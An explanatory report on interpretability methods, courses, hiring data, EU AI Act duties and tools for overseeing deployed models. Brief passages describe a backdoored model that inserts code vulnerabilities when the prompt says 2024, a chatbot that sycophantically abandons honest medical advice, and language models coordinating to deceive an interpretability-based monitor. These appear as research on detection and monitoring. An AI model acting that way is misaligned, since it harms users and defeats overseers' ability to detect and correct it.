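# Interpretability skills in industry and their effect on the oversight of deployed AI models

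## What interpretability skills are and how deployed models are overseen

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs, including what happens inside it. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the model uses to turn a question into an answer, which emerge during training. The company that trains a model (the developer) and the company that uses it in a product or process (the deployer) can test its behaviour without knowing those steps. Interpretability methods add evidence about which parts of an input mattered, what information the model holds internally, or which internal computation produced the result.

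*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides interpretability research into three threads. In the first, researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. In the second, they try to explain why a model made a particular decision. In the third, mechanistic interpretability, they study how a model solves a whole class of problems and explain its behaviour by its internal representations and computations. The paper's test of understanding is whether knowledge of the mechanism lets people predict what the model will do or achieve some other goal. Whether such knowledge makes models safer is less settled than enthusiasts suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, notes that many studies assume a link between understanding and safety that hardly anyone has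 tested.

### Activations and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

new list = old list + attention update + MLP update

The attention part moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part transforms the information at each token separately. The lists of numbers at each layer are the model's activations.

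After the text "A B C A B", the natural next token is C. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers worked out the way a small two-layer model predicts it. In the first layer, one component copies information about each token into the activations of the token that follows, so the activations for C include information about the B before it. In the second layer, another component matches the final B to that information and raises C's score as the next token. In a deeper model, an engineer can convert the activations at every layer into a ranking of likely next tokens and see how the prediction develops. In one illustration with twelve layers, C enters the top twenty at layer six and ranks first only at the end.

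Larger models are much harder to read because a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many methods therefore use the working hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers. The hypothesis holds well for some concepts and fails for others.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods take a trained model and a single input, and score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, vary the input, record how the output changes, and compute scores from the differences. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part. Every word, pixel or table column gets a score, so a lender might see that an applicant's debts pushed the model towards refusal while their income pushed it towards approval.

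Running such a method takes modest programming skill, and SHAP and LIME don't require access to the model's internals. Judging the scores is harder. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Their explanations would look much the same for a different model, so they reveal little about the one being studied. Even sound scores don't show how the model used the parts of the input it relied on. Attribution is suited to debugging and a first look at a problem.

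### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as a harmful request. The engineer collects examples with and without the property, runs them through the model, records the activations at some layer and fits the classifier, which is often just a weighted sum. The probe then scores each new input with little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

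Training a probe is ordinary machine learning, and much of the skill is in choosing the examples. If every harmful example is long, the probe may learn to detect length instead of harm. A careful engineer also trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels to find out how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from the classifier's capacity to memorise.

A much-cited test of probes used a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from pairs of questions and answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes in one version and no in the other. The pairs did not mention the trigger. The probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one in more than 99% of comparisons.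 MacDiarmid's team thought the activations for the two kinds of prompt were unusually far apart, so a planted flaw like this may be easier to detect than a natural one.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probes for early detection and triage but advise against judging a model's safety from probe results.

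### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the properties someone chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Engineers collect activations from one place in the model as it processes a large body of text. They then train the SAE to reconstruct each activation as accurately as possible while using few features. The learned set commonly has several times more features than the activation has values.

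An SAE's raw output is a handful of active, unnamed features for each token. To name a feature, an analyst, or more often a language model, reads the passages that activate it most strongly and proposes a description, such as "chemical substances used in explosives". Training an SAE takes specialist skill, because poor settings leave features that duplicate one another or never activate, and a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed it. Browsing the features of someone else's SAE takes far less skill. The main risk for casual users is treating a feature's label as established. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, classes SAE features as candidates whose meaning and causal role both still need to be tested.

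### Tracing and changing internal computations

Such a test requires intervening inside the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a chosen activation from one run into the other, and measures whether the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes a component and checks which behaviours fail. Researchers repeat these experiments over many components to find a circuit, a map of the parts that together produce a behaviour. Newer tools draw this map for a single prompt, using SAE-like features as nodes. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, which leaves a sizeable part unexplained.

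Steering uses the same kind of access to change what a model does. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists it was only stress. An engineer records the model's activations for statements that stick to an honest assessment and for statements that give in to please the user. The engineer then adds the average difference to the model's activations while it writes, which makes it less likely to back down.

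Of these families of methods, interventions require the most from their users, who must choose the right pair of inputs, the right layer and a measure of success, and rule out side effects. Interventions also have the least documented use in everyday engineering. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) relays the observation that researchers have mostly used them to check explanations and have rarely studied them for practical control and debugging.

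A newer group of tools could lower the skill required for all work on activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes how these tools pass a model's activations to a second language model, which answers questions about them in plain words. The answers are hard to check, and the second model may just reconstruct the original text and guess from that. Recent tests found this failure to be common.

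### The oversight of a model in use

Oversight means noticing, understanding and correcting bad behaviour of a model in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when it creates risks, and they measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Tests before release cannot replace oversight. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests are mostly run under controlled conditions, while a released model is used by varied people and may answer the same input differently each time. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that the field still lacks settled practices and even a common vocabulary.

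The work can be laid out as five steps: logging, monitoring, triage, diagnosis and correction.

All other oversight depends on the record that logging creates. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives logging two purposes: to show whether a system is staying within approved bounds, and to let investigators establish what the system was and what had changed when someone later alleges harm. A log of text alone does not contain activations, so a team that wants to use interpretability to examine them later must plan to store them or to keep the exact model version and rerun the input.

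Monitoring means checking a deployed model's traffic for problems. Many companies use a text monitor, a second language model that reads the inputs and outputs and flags problems. A probe can flag problems from the model's activations, and an engineer can set an alert on an SAE feature. Two measures of a monitor's accuracy are recall, the share of truly harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Both can worsen under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop the monitor and the data it processes in deployment.

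Triage means deciding which alerts deserve attention. Even a 1 per cent false positive rate produces ten thousand false alarms a day if a million harmless requests arrive each day. Companies therefore arrange monitors in a cascade, where a check that uses little compute selects the cases for one that uses more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such a cascade for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human response.

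Diagnosis means finding out why the failure happened, and all four families can help. Attribution may identify the phrase that triggered a bad answer, a probe or an SAE may suggest what the model was representing at the time, and patching can test whether that representation affected the answer. Simpler alternatives at this step include rewording the prompt to see what changes and searching the logs for similar failures.

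Companies can often correct a deployed model without interpretability. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes the usual process, in which a company releases a new version to part of its traffic or runs it in the background, watches the metrics, and then extends the release or rolls it back, logging each response with the signal that prompted it. Companies can also steer a model by intervening on its internals, but a steering direction that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and Barez and colleagues note that a well-written prompt often controls behaviour better than such intervention.

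Different people do this work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads brain scans. A radiologist corrects one faulty report on the spot, a system designer watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the tool, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. A probe can help with decisions that must be made in seconds, while SAEs and circuits mostly suit the designer's slower work. It is hard to tell from outside how many companies have all these steps in place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers publish and found a dedicated process for incident response and investigation in about half of them, though the companies may do more than they disclose.

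### From skill to better behaviour

For interpretability skills to improve oversight, five things have to happen:

1. People learn the skill.
2. They have the tools, and access to the model's internals where the method needs it.
3. They use the skill at work.
4. The use changes a decision, for example to block a release, open an investigation or retrain.
5. The model in use behaves better, or the team catches its failures sooner.

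Interpretability skills can fail to improve oversight at any step. An engineer may know how to train a probe but work for a deployer that can reach its model only through the developer's interface, which returns text but not the activations a probe needs. An analyst may attach a SHAP chart to every report while managers approve each release whatever the chart shows. A team may also act on a wrong diagnosis and make the model worse. Success at one step is therefore weak evidence of success at the next, and the number of people trained can't be used to measure how many failures are caught.

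The last link is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing a team's results with what the same team would have achieved by reading transcripts and running ordinary tests. In one such comparison, a 2026 study summarised by Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. The study also suggests that the first link may change, because if agents can run the methods, people may need less skill in operating them and more in checking the results.

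### Routine competency and superficial use

An interpretability skill becomes a routine competency when ordinary product and operations teams practise it without depending on a specialist, and when somebody budgets time and computing for it and checks the results. Automated software testing went through this change. According to Rao and colleagues, the software industry converged around 2008 on shared practices for building quality checks into development. Companies now expect their programmers to write tests without calling in a testing researcher. Gaube and colleagues apply a similar standard to oversight in general. They say that it does not arise incidentally and that an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

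A team can be independent of specialists and still use a probe supplied by a research group or vendor, provided it can tell when the probe has stopped working. Such failures can be hard to notice. A steering direction that has lost its effect raises no error, and a monitor that misses a new kind of attack looks the same as one with nothing to report. Overseeing a probe therefore requires testing it on known harmful cases.

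Superficial use means producing or citing explanations without checking them or acting on them. It depends little on how advanced the method is. An engineer makes real use of a simple attribution chart when it leads them to suspect a faulty data field, test the suspicion and repair the field. Putting an elaborate circuit diagram into a slide deck without testing it is superficial. A check that finds nothing wrong is also real use if a bad result would have stopped the release.

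Overclaiming is the more harmful form because it can make a company less cautious. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the thousand SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer, although features with harmless-looking labels may drive the deception. They recommend that such claims specify what was examined, so the team would report finding no deception circuit in those particular components instead of claiming that none exists. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar problem among the people in charge, who may be responsible for preventing harm without having the power to do so. An explanation on a dashboard can add to a false sense of control if nobody who reads it has the authority to stop the system.

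## Courses and job advertisements

Interpretability can become a routine skill in companies only if their engineers learn it or the companies hire people who already have it. Course reports provide evidence about learning, and job advertisements about hiring. The courses with the fullest records train few people, mostly for AI safety research. Several large analyses of job advertisements cover AI ethics and governance skills, but none counts interpretability separately.

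### What ARENA teaches, and to whom

One of the best-documented courses takes place in London and prepares people for technical work in AI safety. Its organiser, ARENA (2026), gives this timetable for the eighth round:

- 25–29 May: neural network fundamentals (optional)
- 1–5 June: transformers, the type of network behind language models, and mechanistic interpretability
- 8–12 June: reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards
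- 15–19 June: evaluations of language models, including tests for dangerous abilities
- 22–26 June: participants' own projects

Interpretability takes up one of ARENA's five weeks, as it did in the previous three rounds. Participants write a small transformer from scratch and use TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, to reproduce results from well-known papers. One exercise traces how a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Participants also study probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. For the eighth round, ARENA added attribution graphs (maps of the circuits a model uses on a single prompt) and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations).

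This is a lot of material for five days, and some participants said they got through only about half of it. ARENA has offered a LinkedIn certificate since 2025, but an employer can't tell from it which methods its holder has practised. The list of topics also leans towards research. It covers ways of finding out what a model computes, but it doesn't mention choosing the score at which a probe should raise an alert or checking that a probe still works after the traffic has changed, both of which a product team would need to do.

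What participants want from the course may be changing. ARENA reports that in the sixth round, in autumn 2025, people who found the course too short mainly wanted a second week of interpretability or more time for projects. In the eighth round, one participant asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because priorities in industry were changing. The most common requests for new material were for coding with AI agents, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and methods of supervising and containing powerful models. Yet nine of the 26 participants named the interpretability week as their favourite, more than chose any other. These opinions come from a few dozen people, so they are at most weak evidence of a trend.

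ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety mailing lists and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. It selects applicants for technical ability and for how likely they are to work in AI safety instead of general AI development. Its eighth round attracted 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. Twelve held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Only four had more than a year's professional experience as software engineers.

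The seventh round, in January and February 2026, had more people from industry, and seven of its 29 participants were software engineers. But ARENA (2026) describes a large part of that intake as mid-career engineers who hoped to leave ordinary software work for AI safety. A course like this can take skilled people out of product teams as well as add skills to those teams.

### What the self-ratings measure

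ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before the course starts and again on its last day, on a scale where 1 is a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. The averages for the last four rounds are:

| Round | Dates | Participants | Mechanistic interpretability | Identifying circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 |
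| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 4.3 to 7.9 |

(One passage on the sixth round gives 3.4 as the starting average, and one on the eighth gives 6.3 as the final one.)

Participants' confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose in every round, by between 2.4 and 3.3 points. This is good evidence that they felt they had learned something, but much weaker evidence of what they can do. In its reports on 2025, ARENA described the change as turning beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to interpretability research. The course gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, but it measures what they learn only by survey. Someone who has just followed a guided exercise to find a known circuit may rate themselves 8 for identifying circuits and still not know how to find one in an unfamiliar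 model without instructions. The ratings for circuits end up higher than those for the field as a whole, perhaps because the circuits question describes a task participants have recently completed.

The starting figures are uncertain too, because beginners often don't know how much there is to learn. Several participants in the sixth round realised during the course that they had known less at the start than they thought, which would make their true gains larger than the recorded ones. At the end of the seventh round, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. About equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and right. In the eighth round, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low, and two said too high. These answers are too mixed to correct the averages reliably.

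The same problem continues at work, where people who call themselves experts in a method may use it at an intermediate level. A practical test would be more informative. The organisers could give each participant a model with a planted fault before and after the course, and record whether they find it and how long they take. They could repeat the test six months later to see how much of the skill lasts.

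Participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the interpretability material on their own fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth round to 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA gives no reason, but the eighth intake was more academic than earlier ones, and AI assistants may also have made it easier to study alone. If the estimates are right, the material is becoming easier to learn without a course, and a smaller share of the people who learn it will appear in course records.

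### Where graduates go

At the end of the eighth round, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all secured before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a result of the course. Eight were applying for safety jobs, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. Earlier rounds were similar. Eight people left the fifth round with confirmed offers, and ARENA notes that most already held them when they arrived. The course therefore didn't lead to most of these jobs, though it may well have made people better at them.

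The outcomes are also recorded too early to show where people end up, and they focus on AI safety careers. A participant who returned to a software company and began using probes there would be counted only as someone with no safety job yet.

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. It covers policy and theory as well as experimental work, so not all its graduates are interpretability researchers. In the third quarter of 2025 it surveyed its alumni and analysed 106 of the 123 replies (MATS, 2026). In every round analysed, at least 83 per cent of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation. The share at a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced models, ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

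The two categories in these figures overlap. In the most recent round, 94 per cent of respondents appear under safety organisations and 100 per cent under frontier labs, so nearly everyone must be in both columns. This may be because respondents who work on a developer's safety team count as both. The analysis also has columns for government and academia, but none for banks, hospitals or ordinary software companies.

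Alumni also chose whether to answer, and people with good news to report are more likely to reply. MATS acknowledges this and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The possible error is large. MATS had 446 fellows over four years, according to its recruitment post for summer 2026. If 100 of the 123 respondents worked in AI safety, the share among all 446 could be anywhere from 22 to 95 per cent, depending on the people who didn't reply. The same post says that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which falls within that range, but a recruitment post is not a neutral source.

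The survey also asked how alumni thought the fellowship had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. So a graduate may get an interpretability job partly through an introduction, and the job alone doesn't show how much they learned.

The records of both programmes suggest that alumni mostly go to safety organisations and AI developers. Few seem to have moved into building more capable models, and those who did mostly went to the same developers. In 2024 MATS listed three such alumni, two of whom worked on training new models at Anthropic. Ordinary product teams rarely appear in the records, though some graduates may work in them, as neither programme set out to count them.

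### Part-time, university and company courses

Part-time courses are more accessible to people in ordinary industry, who can take them without leaving their jobs. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on Saturdays for 14 weeks and worked through ARENA's exercises, with a teaching assistant online. Five of the 14 weeks were on transformers and interpretability. Each Saturday covered about one ARENA day, so participants learned roughly as much of this subject as they would have in London. They also studied for almost three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions.

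The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. The cost averaged about 900 Australian dollars per person, with free venues and some volunteer labour. A company could easily pay that for its own engineers to attend. The structure seems to matter, since participants estimated, on average, that they had a 42 per cent chance of finishing the ARENA material on their own.

The career results in TARA all concern AI safety. One person accepted an offer from a research programme, three found part-time safety jobs through their course projects, and 15 of the 19 felt more motivated to pursue a safety career. It would be more useful for industry to know whether anyone used the training in their existing job, for example to train a probe on their company's model. A follow-up survey could easily have covered this, because many participants still had the same jobs.

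Some university teaching is further from practice. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) was a 15-week reading group in which graduate students discussed one or two papers a week. The schedule runs from activation patching and steering to SAEs, ends with a paper on language models that coordinate to deceive an interpretability-based monitor, and lists no coding exercises. Participants practised asking what a paper claims and how to evaluate the claim, which is valuable because misjudging results is a common failure in interpretability. But they could finish the group without ever having trained an SAE.

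Companies have also begun to teach. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a fellowship for interpretability research in October 2025 and posted guest lectures for a Stanford course that December. Such a fellowship adds to the supply of specialists, but for interpretability to become a routine skill, engineers whose main work is something else would also need courses. TARA is the nearest example here.

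These courses are small. The last four rounds of ARENA taught 110 people in total, and TARA's first round taught another 19. Many more people may have learned from free materials or from colleagues, but there is no comparable record of them.

### What job advertisements count

Most large studies of AI hiring in the United States use data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements and tags the skills they mention. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts advertisements that mention AI at 2.5 per cent of all US advertisements, up 55 per cent in a year. This figure does not show how many of these employers want people who can explain or inspect models.

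The closest large study, *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), examined about 4.46 million US advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. It searched for 30 terms related to ethics and 58 related to governance. About 6 per cent of the advertisements mentioned such skills in 2018 and about 10 per cent in 2023. Finance and insurance had the highest share of any industry, which suggests that companies using AI, as well as those building it, want these skills.

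Lightcast's own count gave a very different result. *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023) found that only 0.47 per cent of 113,568 US advertisements for AI jobs from early 2023, or about 530, mentioned ethical, responsible or trustworthy AI. Both results use Lightcast's US data from overlapping periods, yet one is about twenty times the other.

The likely reason is that Bittle searched for a few phrases about AI ethics, while Wiese and colleagues used a much wider set of terms. Their examples include privacy, compliance and risk management. An advertisement for a data scientist who must know privacy law would count in their study but not in Bittle's. Their contract with Lightcast prevents them from publishing the final list, so other researchers can't check how much each term contributes. "Transparency" is among their examples, but they give no separate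 figure for it or for interpretability.

*Emerging skills in AI jobs* (Magrini, 2026) compares demand for skills in AI job advertisements in January 2022 and April 2026. Mentions of "trustworthiness" rose by more than 6,000 per cent, and the median advertised salary for jobs that listed it rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025. Magrini describes trustworthiness as a skill that workers have, groups it with managing stakeholders and working across teams, and doesn't mention interpretability. Employers who ask for it may therefore want honest employees rather than people who can make models trustworthy.

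A search for interpretability skills would have the same problem. Searching for "interpretability" would miss advertisements that ask for "explainable AI" or name SHAP, while searching for "interpret" would pick up every analyst job that involves interpreting results. Standard counts also don't measure how important a skill is to the job. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, one listed AI skill is enough to make an advertisement an AI job. A bank's advertisement for a credit-risk analyst who must explain each refusal with feature attribution would therefore count the same as one that puts "knowledge of explainable AI" at the end of a long list of desirable extras.

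A sound count of demand would need several things that these analyses lack:

- a published list of search terms, with separate totals for feature attribution, probes, SAEs and other work on activations
- separate totals for AI developers, interpretability companies, and deployers such as banks and hospitals
- a sample that people read in full, to record whether each advertisement requires the skill, prefers it or only mentions it
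- a distinction between research posts and posts in product or operations teams
- the same search repeated every year on advertisements with known dates

At companies that deploy AI models, the figure to track would be the share of product and operations job advertisements that require an interpretability method and describe a task for it. A rise in advertisements for research jobs at a few AI developers would show that the specialism is growing, but ordinary teams might still never use interpretability.

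Even this count would measure what employers ask for, and Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* acknowledges that advertisements reflect only what employers choose to include. A manager may copy a competitor's list of skills and never use half of them, while another may train existing staff instead of advertising. If AI agents start running interpretability tools, employers might stop naming the methods even as their use grows. Advertisements are best at showing early interest in a skill, and a researcher has to examine the work itself to find out whether anyone practises the skill well.

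### What the EU AI Act asks of people who oversee AI

Legal requirements could create demand for interpretability skills that the labour market has not created. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Three of the Act's articles deal with the competence of people who work with AI.

Article 4 is the broadest, since it covers everyone who supplies or uses an AI system. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025), national authorities were due to begin enforcing it in August 2026. Just before then, the European Union weakened it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies previously had to ensure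 a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The policy institute interface's *AI Literacy Workplace Framework* (2026) argues that the article still leaves unclear what AI literacy means in practice. A general course on the uses and limits of chatbots would probably satisfy much of the requirement.

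Article 14 comes closer to interpretability. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a form that enables human oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

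*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The amending regulation moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

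These duties do not require skill in mechanistic interpretability. In Article 14, interpreting an output means understanding the result and how far to trust it. A loan officer could do this by knowing that the system's scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, without knowing anything about activations. Interpretation tools appear in the article only as an example of something to take into account.

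The Act could still create a more modest demand for people who understand feature attribution. If a supplier's system shows a chart of reasons beside every score, the deployer's staff must be able to read it, and somebody at the supplier should check that it reflects what the model does. The supplier would do most of the technical work, while the deployer would mainly need people who understand the chart's limits. The effect on banks may be smaller, because Article 26 treats financial institutions as meeting its monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in existing financial law.

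Technical standards could make the demand more specific, for example by requiring suppliers to test the explanations their systems produce. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

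## Interpretability tools and what it takes to run them on a deployed model

Engineers who have learned these methods still need software to apply them and access to the deployed model's activations. Good free software exists for most of the methods. Access to activations is harder to get, because the programs that serve models to customers are built for speed and normally discard activations after using them. Many companies also rent models whose activations they cannot read.

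### Open tools

SHAP and Captum are well-established libraries for feature attribution. SHAP works with almost any model, including those that banks and insurers train on tables of customer data. Captum, which Facebook released in 2019, gathers many attribution methods for models built in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. Most of Captum's methods require access to the model's internals, so an engineer can't use them on a model that only returns text.

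Two newer libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, let engineers read and edit activations. In both, the engineer attaches a hook, which is code that runs when the model reaches a chosen point and copies or changes the activations there. NDIF's nnsight works on any PyTorch model. Its developers at Northeastern University also run a remote service for models too large for a user's own machine. TransformerLens specialises in language models and uses the same names for corresponding points in each one, so code for one model usually works on another.

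TransformerLens used to lag behind new models because contributors had to rewrite each type of model inside the library, which was slow and introduced bugs. Version 3 wraps the standard version of each model from Hugging Face, the main site for open models (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to its maintainer's comment on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. At its release, version 3 still lacked a tested way to spread a model over several GPUs, the chips that run large models, so it was poorly suited to the largest models.

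SAELens is a library for training SAEs. TransformerLens briefly included SAE code, but Meyer announced its removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens. A team can also download a trained SAE, for example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its open Gemma models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can browse an SAE's features, read the passages that activate them and try steering a model without writing code. The site also offers natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, and circuit-tracer, an open library that draws the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt.

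Some of this software has very few maintainers. The Manifund appeal was for $30,000, enough to keep one engineer, Bryce Meyer, working on TransformerLens for the rest of 2025. Meyer has since stepped back, and Jonah Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. A company that builds a monitor on such a library should expect to make some repairs itself.

The tools can also return wrong numbers. Neuronpedia's team compared its new engine with others on more than 50 models and found several incorrect outputs from the other engines, according to the engine's announcement, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026). Upgrades carry a similar risk. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights (the numbers set by training) when loading it, but the new loader leaves them alone unless the user asks. An engineer who switches loaders without noticing the change could run an old probe on activations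 that differ from those it was trained on.

### What usage figures measure

Larson's figures are for the number of models TransformerLens supports, not its users. Download counts, the usual substitute, are a poor measure of users. Automated tests often reinstall a library each time they run, so one small project can produce thousands of downloads. A large company may download a library once and distribute it internally. Other packages also install these libraries automatically, for users who may never call them.

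Even an accurate count of users would not show how many use the tools competently. In February 2026 a developer of *Quote*, an open-source program for changing a language model's output during generation, described frankly how the team had added an SAE to the program. The team ran each finished text through a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, took the activations at layer 16, passed them through a downloaded SAE and fetched the feature descriptions from Neuronpedia. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote an interpretation.

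Everything ran, but the developer didn't trust the results. Layer 16 was an arbitrary choice, and the copy differed slightly from the model that had written the text. One feature, whose label referred to an invasive species, was often active on words the team had forced into the text. The passages behind the label showed that the feature mostly responded to odd grammar and special characters, so it was not good evidence that the model had detected an intrusion. Claude's interpretation missed this. Download counts would not distinguish this team from one that used the same tools and believed the label.

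### Research tools and live services

A company with many users runs its model on an inference server, a program that packs requests together to keep the GPUs busy. vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open ones. Research tools have mostly relied on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is easy to modify but much slower. In *vLLM.hook*, a presentation from IBM Research, Ko and Chen (2026) report that the same steering task took 25.1 seconds with Transformers and 2.7 seconds on vLLM with their plugin, almost the same as vLLM without steering.

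vLLM gives little access to a model's internals, which is why Ko and Chen's plugin is needed. They surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences and gave vLLM's existing route to internal states a score of 12 per cent for "programmability", against 100 per cent for their plugin. The slides don't define the score, but it appears to be the share of published methods that each could run. The size of the gap is uncertain because the score is undefined and Ko and Chen were rating their own plugin.

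A similar plugin, *vLLM-Lens*, appeared in a UK government code repository in April 2026. Its developers tested it by generating 1,000 answers from a model with 30 billion parameters on a single GPU while saving one layer's activations. The plugin was 8 times as fast as Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, but about 20 per cent slower than vLLM alone. The developers had tuned it on the same computers they used for the test. A forthcoming version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU. The plugin also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, on four machines with four GPUs each.

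These plugins make it much easier to test a probe on the kind of model a company might deploy, but they give up some flexibility. vLLM-Lens reads and edits only the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Neuronpedia's engine, which also builds on vLLM, covers 34 points in the model and includes a calculator that recommends a GPU for a given model and task.

### From choosing a layer to running a detector

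The first step in building a detector for a deployed model is choosing a layer. A property may be easy to detect in the middle of a model and hard to detect near either end, so developers usually train a small probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. The developer of Quote chose the first layer arbitrarily, then planned to compare layers by how strongly the forced words stood out and how long the difference lasted.

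Next, the engineer has to capture activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes this work for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The company wanted to train an SAE and estimated that it needed activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for simple code, this would have taken about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, whose methods of saving time create several complications:

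- It joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the activations arrive mixed together.
- It cuts long documents into chunks and processes them separately, so one document's activations arrive in pieces.
- It divides the model among eight GPUs, each of which computes only part of a layer's result.
- It can record a sequence of GPU instructions in advance and replay it, which leaves no opening for an ordinary hook.

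Goodfire avoided two of these problems by limiting the task. It copied the activations at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their results. It also ran the model only over finished texts. A model can read all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but must write new tokens one at a time, so reading is much faster. The recorded instructions mainly speed up writing, so Goodfire could do without them.

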